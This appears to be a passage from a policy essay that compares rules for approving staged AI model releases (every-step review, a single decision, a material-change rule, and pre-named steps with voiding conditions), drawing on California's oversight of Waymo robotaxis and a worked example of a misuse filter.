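A series of small, unexamined steps can add up to a release that nobody approved. Suppose a developer makes 20 minor changes in a year, each of which raises the chance of serious misuse by 5%. Someone could reasonably call each change immaterial, but together they multiply the risk by 1.05^20, or about 2.7.

An every-step rule means somebody looks at all 20 steps, but it helps only if that person compares each change with the original decision. California's speed rule is a good example. A company can raise its cars' maximum speed by 10 miles per hour without new approval, but if it later adds another 10, it needs approval because the total is 20 above the approved speed. An AI developer could similarly compare its users, flags and functions with those at the last full determination instead of the previous launch.

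The rule also makes clear who is responsible for each step. If each step had required a signature, Google would at least have had a record of who approved opening Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users, and why.

To cover growth between launches as well, a developer would have to treat growth past some limit as a step or add a regular review.

### Delay, routine approvals and rivals

Outside approval can take months. Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission on 28 January 2026 to approve a larger service area and a new vehicle, and the commission's approval letter is dated 14 August, more than six months later (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). Such waits aren't unusual, as the commission says in its log of requests that it commonly suspends them for further review. Existing services can continue in the meantime, which makes the delay less disruptive.

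If an AI developer waited six months before each step in the worked example, the free tier would open after about 18 months and the Philippine launch would follow after two years. The developer might then skip the preview and launch to everyone at once, which would be worse than a staged rollout with lighter reviews. An internal decision based on existing tests could take days, so delay is a stronger argument against slow outside approval than against requiring a decision at every step.

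Frequent approvals can also become routine. If executives approve 40 steps a year and refuse none, it's hard to know whether they are reading the evidence. But reviews can matter even when refusals are rare. The FDA rarely orders a clinical hold, yet about 30% of drugs never get past Phase 1, and about two thirds of the rest never get past Phase 2. A developer could count the launches it delayed, scaled back or changed because of its own tests. If that number stayed at zero for years, the reviews would probably be a formality.

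Using different levels of review for different steps would help. The head of safety could handle the Philippine launch with a two-page comparison, so that the chief executive and the board committee could concentrate on the free tier. But somebody must classify each step, and a product team in a hurry has a reason to call its launch minor.

Pressure from rivals can affect any rule, but a developer faces it more often when it has more decisions to make. A chief executive who calmly approved the preview in March may feel differently in July, a week after a competitor has opened a free tier. Setting stopping conditions in March makes it harder to relax the standard quietly, but waiting still has a commercial cost, which the developer bears alone if its competitors have no similar rule. California avoids this problem by applying the same permit rules to every robotaxi company.

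### The case for a single decision

A developer that judged its safeguards against its widest planned audience from the start would have no reason to treat vetting users as a substitute for a good filter. It would also make the decision before customers, investors and journalists expected the next launch, so stopping would be easier. OpenAI may have done something like this for Astra's standard version, which it planned from the start to release broadly.

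However, the single decision has to rely on forecasts. In the example, the developer expects the filter to flag one request in 10,000. If requests from both subscribers and free users trigger it five times as often, the free tier will produce 100,000 flags a day instead of 20,000. The subscriber stage would reveal the higher rate, but a strict one-time rule wouldn't require the developer to act on it.

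It can also be too strict at the beginning. Five hundred trusted biologists could help the developer learn which harmless requests the filter blocks. If the filter must be ready for the general public before the biologists get access, the developer loses their help when it's most useful. This matters less for a model with modest capabilities, for which a single broad decision may be enough.

The material-change rule avoids both problems if the first record is specific. It would require a new decision about the free users once flags exceeded the forecast, but not about New Zealand. However, somebody has to notice that the forecast was wrong, and the every-step rule is better at making people check, although it is less specific about what they should check for.

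### Naming the steps in advance

An intermediate design combines these strengths. The first determination names the steps it covers and the conditions that would void it. OpenAI's newer framework already has the company record conditions that could undo its reasoning, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already choose trigger points for lighter evaluations. For the invented model, the record could cover 500 testers, 2 million subscribers and 50 million free users, all in English. It could lapse if any of the following happened:

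- The filter flags more than 33,000 requests a day.
- Someone finds a jailbreak that gives serious help with a weapon.
- The developer adds a function, such as web browsing, that its tests didn't include.
- The developer removes or weakens a safeguard named in the record.
- Six months pass.

The record covers the free tier but not the Philippine launch, so the launch needs its own decision. In March the developer doesn't yet have enough reviewers for the free tier, but it could approve that step in the record on condition that the full team first passes the one-week trial. The head of safety would then confirm the result, which is much quicker than making a new determination. The developer would make two full determinations instead of four, provided nothing voided the first.

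Waymo's 2026 expansion was broadly similar. The commission's August decision covered 18 counties and let Waymo more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). Waymo chose the pace, planning to begin in San Diego while it continued to validate its technology in Sacramento. It promised to use its own safety framework to guide the expansion.

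Three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November, and a day later another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The agency called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" but let the cars continue on ordinary streets (Land Line, 2026, *California to Waymo*). An AI developer's record could also lapse in part, so that a fault in web browsing would end browsing without closing the free tier.

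Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May because its cars were entering construction zones. It issued a recall, then resumed the rides later in the year. By November, the DMV had concluded that the earlier fixes hadn't worked. Waymo had followed a sensible procedure but wrongly judged that its cars were ready, and an outside agency had the power to overrule it.

AI developers usually make both judgements themselves. Under the intermediate design, a developer would still decide how many steps to include, and it could write a record that covers every country and product it might ever expand to. It would also set the limits, so a company that expects 22,000 flags a day could choose 33,000, or 100,000 if it wanted to avoid another review. Publishing the limits would let outsiders object, but some details could help attackers.

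Even good limits would leave some room for judgement. People can disagree about whether a jailbreak gives "serious help", as Anthropic and the US government did over Fable 5. No list can cover a danger nobody has thought of, so the record also needs a general clause, such as one that voids the record when new evidence makes severe harm significantly more likely. The DMV's power to act against an "imminent hazard" serves the same purpose, and the company that runs the cars doesn't decide when it applies. A developer could let an outside reviewer decide when its own clause applies, or at least an employee whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.
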